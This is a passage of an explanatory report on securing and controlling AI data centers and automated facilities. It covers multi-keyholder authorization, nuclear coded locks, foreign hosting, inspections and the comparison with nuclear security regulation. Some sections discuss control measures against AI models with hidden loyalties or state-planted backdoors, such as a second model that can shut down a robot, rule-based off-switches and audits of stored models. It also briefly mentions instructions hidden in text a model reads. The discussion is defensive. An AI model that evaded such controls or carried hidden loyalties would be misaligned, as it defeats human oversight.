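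The number of keyholders needed should depend on the command. Since a wrongful stop usually does less damage than other wrongful commands, an owner might let any two keyholders stop a facility but require four to load new software or change what a factory makes. Forethought similarly suggests requiring more approvers for larger changes to the objectives of autonomous weapons, and perhaps letting a court veto unlawful orders.

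Corrupt keyholders can also withhold approval. If stopping a dangerous facility requires approval from three of five keyholders, an attacker who wants it to keep running has to win over three of them, or four if only two approvals are required.

Sharing keys costs time. Reaching three people at night may take half an hour, so automatic network defenses can't depend on it.

### When keyholders are not independent

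The calculation assumes that each holder becomes corrupt independently of the others. Suppose instead that each holder's 5 percent chance of being corrupt includes a 2 percent chance that a shared employer orders all five to approve a harmful command. The risk of misuse under the three-of-five rule then rises from 0.12 percent to about 2 percent, and adding keyholders from the same company would not bring it below 2 percent.

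Having all the keyholders under one government creates the same problem, since an emergency decree could compel them all. Keyholders therefore need to work for different employers and live in different countries, and no single organization should have enough keys to reach the threshold. Dispersed keyholders are harder to gather in an emergency, and some may come from countries whose interests conflict with the owner's.

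Shared software can defeat a rule that several keyholders must approve a command, even if all of them are honest. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Several people had to approve the transfer, but they all used the same wallet service, which the thieves had altered to show them a routine transaction. Keyholders at a data center or factory should check each command on devices from different suppliers, preferably simple ones used only for that purpose.

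Emergencies also tend to put divided keys back under one organization's control. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, requires at least three of seven outside keyholders to take part when it uses the system's main signing key. In April 2020, keyholders who couldn't travel because of the pandemic sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff. ICANN streamed the ceremony so that outsiders could watch, but for a time it held keys that the rule was meant to keep apart.

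### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The coded lock on a nuclear weapon, known as a permissive action link, is the oldest precedent for withholding control of a machine from someone who already has it. Around 1960 the United States had many nuclear weapons in Europe, some mounted on allied aircraft with only a few American guards nearby. Visiting members of Congress worried that allied troops or a rogue officer could take one and use it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons.

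A locked nuclear weapon won't arm until someone enters a code that only higher command can release. Later versions of the lock disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Someone who seizes a locked weapon has the nuclear material but can't immediately use the bomb.

These locks protect against theft and disobedience, but they don't divide the decision to use the weapons. The American president alone can order a launch. Carrying out the order resembles threshold authorization, because launching Minuteman missiles normally requires commands from two of a squadron's five underground launch centers, each staffed by two officers. This protects against a rogue crew, but not against a reckless order from the president.

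Military commanders worried about the opposite failure, that a lock would stop them from using a weapon when they needed it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force had kept the missiles' codes set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nobody would lack them in a war. The Air Force denied this. Britain's missile submarines have no coded locks, because an attack could destroy London before anyone sent the code. Britain accepts a greater risk that a crew will misuse the missiles in order to reduce the risk that they can't be launched when needed.

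After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept control of the codes needed to use them. Ukraine might have bypassed the locks with enough time and money, but it gave up the warheads instead, and the last left in 1996. A coded lock can therefore make a weapon much less useful to whoever holds it, though perhaps not forever.

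### Data centers with two masters

A data center abroad also puts the machines in one country and much of the control over them in another. The owner can cut off the host country's access, stop the software and refuse to supply new chips, while the host country can cut the power, arrest the staff and seize the building.

The Gulf attracts AI data centers with cheap energy and accommodating regulation, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. The United Arab Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in exchange for American chips, Reuters reports. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company that leads the country's planned AI campus. Control on the host country's side may therefore be as concentrated as in any AI company.

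The US government keeps much of its power over these sites through permission to buy chips. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that a rule from July lets G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without an export license until April 6, 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must ask US officials for continued access, and the rule doesn't define what becoming American would involve. Most of the software is American too. Washington can slow the campus's growth by refusing permission to buy more chips, but the chips already there would keep working.

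The American owners also face uncertainty from their own government. In November 2026, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026).

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) focuses on the host government's power. Even a close ally may have legal authority to make a company disclose data or change its operations. The host also gains leverage in any dispute if the United States comes to depend on sites that are expensive to replace. Brookings plans further papers on which work can go in which country and under what conditions, and doesn't conclude that foreign hosting is unacceptable. The charitable arm of Google, which builds data centers around the world, funds the project.

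A host government can gain control of a site through regulation, without sending soldiers. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that a government may change its rules on tax, energy, data or national security once they have spent the money and can't move the building. Investment treaties sometimes let an owner claim compensation, but arbitration usually takes years and may not restore access to the machines.

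What a host gains by seizing the building depends on how the owner has protected it. If the model weights are encrypted and the keys are erased when the power goes off, the host gets the chips but no frontier model. It could still use the chips to run models that anyone can download, unless they need regular licenses. In that case it would first have to defeat the licensing, much as Ukraine would have had to get around Moscow's codes. Licenses shift power from the host to the owner, so a host that understands this may demand a say in who issues them.

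G42 proposes "digital embassies," which would bring in another government by storing and processing a foreign country's data in G42's centers under that country's law. Agreements between governments would establish this legal control and Core42 would enforce it technically, according to Computer Weekly's *G42 introduces Digital Embassies framework for sovereign AI*. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reports that Estonia and Monaco already keep data in Luxembourg on similar terms. By January 2026, Saudi Arabia had drafted but not enacted a law with several versions, from full autonomy for the guest country to a mixed system in which Saudi courts would assist foreign ones.

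Such an agreement gives the guest country a legal claim if the host breaks it. It doesn't give the guest control of the electricity, and the chips may still depend on American approval. A guest that can't tolerate an interruption needs a working copy of its systems elsewhere.

Shared keys could help prevent any one party from issuing commands alone. The owner, the host and a third country might each hold one of three keys, with two needed to load a new model. Shared keys can't prevent the host from shutting down the site, since it can always cut the power.

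### Local overrides and mutual inspection

A manual switch on site works in seconds and doesn't depend on a distant controller. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that follows fixed rules, so that stopping them doesn't depend on an AI model behaving as intended. A factory could have a local version that physically disconnects the robots' power while leaving safety equipment on.

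An intruder or a disgruntled employee can also use the switch. Requiring two people to operate two switches together, in separate rooms, reduces this risk and adds a delay of perhaps a minute. The switches also have to be somewhere the robots can't block, or the controller could order the robots to keep people away.

Under mutual inspection, the owner and the host each let the other's inspectors examine the site. Inspectors who visit on 12 random days a year have about a 64 percent chance of catching a violation that lasts 30 days, but only about a 3 percent chance of catching one that lasts a day. Such visits could be enough to detect a hidden training run, but a factory that can switch to making weapons overnight needs permanent inspectors or sensors.

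Inspection visits may interrupt work for hours, and any inspector could be a spy. Escorts and covered equipment protect secrets, but they also help a cheater hide things. Davidson suggests another kind of inspection, in which AI companies store copies of their models securely so that auditors can test them for hidden loyalties years later, with better tools. A digital fingerprint could confirm that the stored copy matches the model in use. Storing a copy doesn't slow the company down, but it gives thieves another target.

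### Verification without a trusted chip

A chip can report which software it started with, but a rival government has little reason to trust this report if its opponent designed the chip. Tampering can be extremely hard to find. Researchers have shown how to hide a flaw by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without adding any visible parts.

Engineers are therefore working on systems in which each side needs to trust only its own computers. One design would work like this:

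1. A passive splitter copies the light that travels through the data center's fiber-optic cables. It contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it.
2. Simple devices turn the copied traffic into fingerprints and send only those to the inspecting country. The owner keeps the traffic itself.
3. The inspecting country later picks fingerprints at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers at the site.
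4. Each side's computers there repeat the work and check whether it followed the agreed rules. Only a short result leaves, after the owner has checked that it contains nothing else.

The owner can't rewrite the record afterward, because altered data would no longer match the fingerprints. The inspecting country needs to check only a small part of it. If 3,000 randomly chosen jobs all pass, the country can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of all recorded jobs broke the rules, however large the data center is. This assumes that any job that broke the rules would fail its check.

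The system should hardly slow the data center because it does its checks later, but this delay also means it detects abuse only after the fact. A controller who expects to win within a day may not care about being caught a week later. The equipment could also leak secrets, so both sides would have to guard it. An innocent fault might look like cheating, and checking known sites would not reveal a secret site. Engineers have built some of the components for other purposes, but the complete system is still only a design.

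### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Automated systems could also refuse some orders, as people do. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties or get around security. It suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

Someone has to decide what AI systems will refuse to do, and limits set by a company may not last. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes a dispute in which Anthropic didn't want the US Defense Department to use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. The paper argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should set these limits. A law would also be harder to avoid than one company's rules, since a customer who dislikes those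 rules can buy from another company.

The law may be unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that an AI system could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting reasonably and in good faith. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, worries that perfectly law-abiding machines could make countries too stable, noting that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson concedes that he hasn't thought enough about how much good has come from breaking the law. He says that when a government automates its army, it builds in some answer to the question of whom the machines will support.

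Software can check a clear order almost instantly, but a doubtful one may have to wait hours or days for a person or a court. An attacker can also feed the system false information to make an illegal order look lawful or to make the guards refuse a lawful one.

### Several facilities and several suppliers

A controller who has only a small share of total AI capacity is limited even without keys or inspections. Forethought recommends that governments avoid concentrating AI development in a single project unless other risks require it, and that militaries buy AI from several independent developers. The developers must also use different AI systems in their own work, because a hidden loyalty in a shared system could spread to the AI that each of them builds.

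In Davidson's example, a robot runs on OpenAI's model, and Anthropic's model can shut it down. If one model is secretly loyal to someone, the other probably isn't loyal to the same person. The second model may slow each action slightly, and if it is too sensitive, it will keep stopping the robot when it is doing nothing wrong.

Separate facilities also protect against a controller that fails. In Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026), the consultant Jesse Marks recommends contracts that let critical AI systems move to allied countries within minutes of a disruption. That is fast enough for many uses, but a move that quick is possible only if the other site already has a copy of the model and enough free chips.

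Dividing control increases the risk of theft because more people and places have something worth stealing. With four equal sites under separate control, no controller has more than a quarter of the capacity, but a thief who wants the model needs to break into only the weakest site.

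## Where the comparison with nuclear sites holds and where it fails

After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026, more people began to ask whether such sites need protection like that of nuclear plants. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that former officials, industry insiders and lawyers wanted companies to rehearse worst cases and perhaps bring security at their sites closer to nuclear standards. They worried mainly about how many others depend on these sites. One vendor described "an incredible uptick" in inquiries about security services, and some owners had bought robot guard dogs.

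The article appeared the day after a House subcommittee heard four witnesses on the subject, on April 29. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that the subcommittee hearing debated a more modest step, giving data centers their own place on the federal list of critical infrastructure. In written testimony, Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, noted that three companies hold 63 percent of the market. In October 2025 an accidental fault in one Amazon region disrupted airlines, phone companies and banks within a day, and Montgomery expected sabotage to cause worse disruption.

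The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) describes a June hearing on AI and cybersecurity more generally. The committee scheduled another hearing, *Not If, But When*, for December 10 on the country's readiness for a major incident.

### Kilograms and copies

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, an international treaty, sorts material by weight. Its strictest category starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) calls access to such material the main bottleneck for a terrorist group that wants a crude bomb. Guarding and counting the material therefore does much to prevent such a group from building one.

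Nuclear sites can check for theft by weighing their material, but an equivalent check doesn't work for model weights because copying them leaves the original in place. An AI company can only monitor activity, such as how much data left the building and who used the decryption keys. This is weaker evidence, because inspecting a file later can't show that someone copied it.

Chips have serial numbers, and a stolen chip is missing from the site, so inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry of advanced chips with random audits.

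The nuclear rule that protection should match the possible harm also applies to AI, but AI has no measure as good as kilograms of nuclear material. Companies often learn what a model can do only after training it, so governments have used the amount of computing as a rough guide. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold in 2024. A fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as it did from 2012 to 2023, matching a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will take only an eighth of that in two years, which is below the threshold.

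### The harm if protection fails

A damaged reactor can spread radiation to people nearby, and a second reactor elsewhere doesn't help them. Each country decides what level of release is unacceptable, and Lackner and Kara say this usually means harm to people outside the fence. A wrecked data center rarely harms its neighbors, and another site can take over its work. The nuclear approach of spending almost any amount to defend one target therefore needs changing. Most owners should put money into spare parts and second sites before they heavily fortify a single site.

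This is less true of a data center that hospitals or power companies can't do without. The American Security Project calls the ability to keep such sites running "continuity of compute" and considers it critical to the country. But either several ordinary sites or one very secure site can provide that continuity.

For theft, the comparison with nuclear material is much closer. A stolen model that can help people build weapons or break into computers could do harm anywhere, and little of that harm would fall on its owner. Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, gives the example in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay for a defense. Nevo adds that a company that invests heavily in security may fall behind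 rivals that don't. Both problems are good reasons for binding rules, though they don't settle what the rules should require.

### The speed of a theft

The nuclear sequence of detection, delay and response can also work against a thief on the network, where a limit on outgoing data provides the delay. The comparison fails after a theft. Stolen plutonium gives off radiation that search teams may detect, and the thief still has to build a bomb, so the police have some time to find the material. A copied model can run as soon as the thief has enough chips, and nobody can take it back.

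The owner or government can still withhold the decryption key or the chips a thief needs to use a stolen model. An encrypted copy without its key is something like a warhead with a coded lock. Controls on chips may keep a criminal group from running a very large model, but they would do little to stop a state that already has data centers.

### Who needs access

Several hundred people work at a typical American nuclear plant, but few of them handle fuel. At an AI company, many researchers have to experiment on the model itself. The company can copy the nuclear two-person rule for the rare task of moving weights, but applying it to everyday research would nearly halt that research.

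Background checks carry over better to AI companies, if the law changes. Federal law requires nuclear plants to have the FBI check the fingerprints of anyone who will work there unescorted. No comparable law covers AI companies. Nevo thinks stricter screening of their staff may need exceptions in employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent.

AI companies have to guard against attacks from their own customers, who send text to the model all day. Nuclear plants don't have this problem because people who buy electricity can't send anything to the reactor. The US standards institute NIST has drafted guidance that covers attacks made through customers' ordinary access, such as distillation and instructions hidden in the text a model reads, neither of which nuclear practice helps to prevent.

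### The value of uninterrupted work

A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces about 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $1.2 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. A data center that loses $100 million in a month of downtime loses about $3.3 million a day. Either loss is enough to make a manager hesitate over an alarm that may be false. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an intrusion.

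Reactor designers deal with this by setting limits in advance. If certain readings cross them, the reactor shuts down automatically, and nobody has to weigh the lost revenue first. The method suits a training run well if false alarms are rare, because the run can resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. If the company saves one every 30 minutes, a stop wastes 15 minutes of work on average, plus the time spent investigating. Checkpoints are also complete models that someone could steal, and the Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards don't protect them well enough.

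Mock attacks don't have to interrupt the work either, if a data center brings in a second shift of guards as nuclear plants do. Testing the computer defenses is riskier, since a mistake could corrupt a real training run.

### How fast the assets become outdated

Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so stolen bomb material stays usable indefinitely. A model loses its commercial value much faster, because competitors learn to train equally good ones with less computing. Security that holds for two years may therefore be enough to protect a model as a trade secret.

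Protecting a model only until a better one appears may not be enough if the model can help someone make a weapon. A better model doesn't make the older one less dangerous. The danger falls only when defenses improve, for example through vaccines or repaired software.

The speed of change also affects inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff proposed inspecting cybersecurity at nuclear plants every three years, which makes some sense for equipment that changes slowly. An AI company could replace its best model several times in that period, so inspectors would have to come more often. Rules would also have to specify the result a company must achieve, because a list of approved techniques would soon be obsolete. Buildings are an exception because, as IAPS points out, security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the start than to add later. The rules for walls and shielded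 rooms therefore have to anticipate the threats of the next decade.

### Institutions that AI sites lack

| | American nuclear power plant | American AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plant and inspects its security | No single security regulator |
| Defined attacker | The design basis threat, which binds the owner | RAND's levels, which are voluntary |
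| Tests | Mock armed attacks every three years | Whatever the owner arranges |
| Armed guards | Federal rules require them | The owner decides, within state law |
| Attack in wartime | Special treaty protection, which the United States has not accepted | The ordinary rules for civilian buildings |

WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, lists other federal rules that affect data centers, including reviews of foreign investment, limits on foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls. These rules restrict who may own a site, see its data or use its chips, but they don't specify what kind of attack the building must withstand. In April, Bloomberg Government found no sign that the Trump administration wanted new security requirements for data centers. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish how they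 secure unreleased weights, but doesn't set a minimum level of security.

Belfield thinks nuclear-style regulation would suit frontier AI because training needs large, expensive and visible sites. The AI chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He proposes starting with risk assessments before large training runs, then adding stricter security and audits of data centers. Companies that refused to comply would not be allowed to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

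He accepts that the case would be much weaker if companies learned to train models with far less computing power or across many scattered sites. He also expects the full international system, with an inspection agency and a treaty on chips, to take years or decades. His plan dates from September 2024, and the US government has not adopted it.

### The draft standards

NIST published its draft, SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that parts of it may end up in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications did.

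The draft covers the computers and how people access, manage and use them. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project, so an owner could follow the whole draft and still have a weak fence. Lessons from nuclear security are most useful in these omitted areas.

NIST also divides responsibility for security among the data center's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, whereas a nuclear license puts it on one company. Shared responsibility is hard to avoid where several companies rent space in the same building, but each may assume that another is handling security.

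Two further standards are in preparation, but neither appears to be available in finished form. In the program for a July workshop, NIST (2026) listed a talk on RAND's "SL3 Standard" and one on a security framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. An SL3 standard would be useful soonest, because SL3 requires much less than SL5 and many companies still don't meet it.

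Companies can't just use existing security standards, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which compared the most common ones with a data center that a single company uses only to train frontier models. Those standards are mostly designed for attackers who cross the edge of a network, where a device can inspect the traffic. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips. It moves too fast to inspect, and there is often nowhere to put an inspection device. An intruder who reaches the network that manages the machines may also be able to spread through the whole cluster.

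The Foundation recommends adding AI-specific rules to NIST's strictest general controls, which is quicker than writing a new set. It also wants agreed names for incidents such as weight theft and checkpoint tampering. A government can't require companies to report an event that nobody has defined. IAPS wants the standard to begin with current best practice and get stricter in stages. Governments could then require a certain stage before buying AI services or allowing chip exports, and insurers could base their prices on the stage reached.

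### Binding rules in other countries

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its NIS2 directive requires larger data center companies to manage security risks, including physical ones, and report serious incidents. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level" of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. That requirement covers models offered in the EU even if the data center is elsewhere.

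The AI Act doesn't define "adequate" protection. Under a voluntary code of practice, each company names the attackers it will defend against, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. In nuclear security the government makes that choice, because an owner who chose the attackers would also be deciding how much to spend on security.

Britain made data centers part of its critical national infrastructure in 2024. A bill introduced in November 2025 would require larger data centers to manage risks and report incidents. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government described such rules as still under consideration. No country appears to require armed guards or government-run mock attacks at AI data centers.

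### Nuclear plants in war

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks on nuclear power stations, dams and dikes, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release radiation or floodwater and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The article also protects weapons that serve solely to defend the station, but it does not protect an interceptor battery at a data center.

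The article protects the people who live near the station from what is inside it. A data center contains nothing comparable, so governments that wanted to protect it would need a different argument, perhaps that hospitals depend on it. They would find it hard to claim immunity for a data center with military customers.

The protection is limited even for nuclear sites. It covers power stations but not enrichment plants, such as those in Iran that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Neither country is a party to the protocol, and the United States rejects the view that Article 56 binds countries that haven't joined. Russia is a party, but its troops fired on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022 and seized it. An equivalent rule for data centers might discourage some attacks, but an owner couldn't rely on it.

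### Critical infrastructure and the agency in charge

The US government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Data centers don't have their own sector. Montgomery says they fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a new sector for AI, including chips, data centers and model weights (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The group wants CISA, the federal cyber defense agency, to lead the new sector.

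According to Johnson, critical infrastructure status gives companies access to federal help, often free, such as security software, warnings about current threats and assistance after an attack. The status doesn't by itself require licenses, inspections or a guard force. Nuclear plants belong to one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but they have guards and mock attacks because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them. Adding AI as a sector would therefore be useful, but it wouldn't bring data center security close to that of nuclear plants.

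CISA may also be too weak for the job. Montgomery cites the agency's own estimate that 40 percent of posts in key areas were vacant, and the president had proposed cutting another $707 million from its budget. CISA's new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly (Geller 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official quoted by Johnson, predicts that agencies will fight over who would lead.

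### A national program

Nevo wants the government to develop the means of reaching SL5 within two or three years, even if companies don't use all of them at once. Intelligence agencies would help AI companies find flaws in their software and warn them about spies, while research agencies would pay for tamper-resistant hardware. The government would also study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, then build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. If those worked, it would build and own full-scale sites and operate them with private partners, as it does with the national laboratories.

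The plan includes a harder version of the force-on-force exercise. Every three months, the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems, using physical break-ins, unknown software flaws and insiders' passwords. They would run 12 rounds of tests in three years, while a nuclear plant gets one inspection with two mock attacks in that time. Having these agencies run the tests also avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a plant stages its own.

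Nevo answers the complaint that security slows AI development by proposing to prepare security measures without deploying them. This works for research, which companies can ignore until they need it. But a country that has only designs and prototypes when a dangerous model appears would still be years away from a finished building.

Nevo puts the cost of the full-scale sites at tens of billions of dollars. An ordinary frontier data center costs about as much, so it is unclear how much the extra security would add. Guards would be a small part of the added cost. Employing 200 guards at $200,000 each would cost $40 million a year, which is 1 percent of the $4 billion a year spent on $20 billion worth of chips that last five years. Special hardware and slower research would probably cost far more.

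### AI data centers on Energy Department land

The government is already offering land for data centers. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants, including Oak Ridge, where Y-12 stands. In April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that a former federal site at Portsmouth, Ohio, was also under evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Energy Officials Pressured to Expand Grid as AI Demand Surges* (2026).

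The main purpose of leasing Department of Energy land for data centers is to get them built and powered quickly. A company that leases land there doesn't automatically get the department's guards or their right to use deadly force. Congress or the department would have to decide whether model weights deserve the same protection as nuclear material.

CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that when AI companies partner with nuclear laboratories, officials could mistake an attempt to steal commercial AI secrets for spying on nuclear weapons, and retaliate much more strongly than they otherwise would. That prospect may deter some thieves, but every company and cloud service connected to the laboratories also gives intruders another way in. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for anyone who uses the shared data and keeping the most sensitive information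 inside the laboratories.

### Secrecy and state power

Nuclear regulation produces many public documents, including license applications and environmental reviews. Lackner and Kara report experts' concern that AI models could combine these documents to find a plant's weak points and even guess what officials had blacked out. Licensing data centers the same way would give attackers similar material. If the government kept it secret, the public couldn't judge whether the sites were safe or know what was being done there. Publishing the test results while withholding the layouts would be a reasonable compromise.

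Government-owned SL5 sites would also put the most capable AI under the control of whoever runs the government. Belfield prefers a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies, which he thinks would be more legitimate and harder to misuse. A joint project would still concentrate frontier training in one organization, so the partners would need real power to refuse.

Critics already object to the smaller step of critical infrastructure status. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, writes that the status would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about American citizens. His unnamed sources predict that the main effect would be more surveillance of people who criticize AI, though data center companies already talk regularly to the FBI. Some opponents of data centers are violent, but most are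 not. Bloomberg Government mentions a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data center. Congress could limit the exchange to evidence of planned violence or computer intrusion, and require an outside body to check what the companies pass on.
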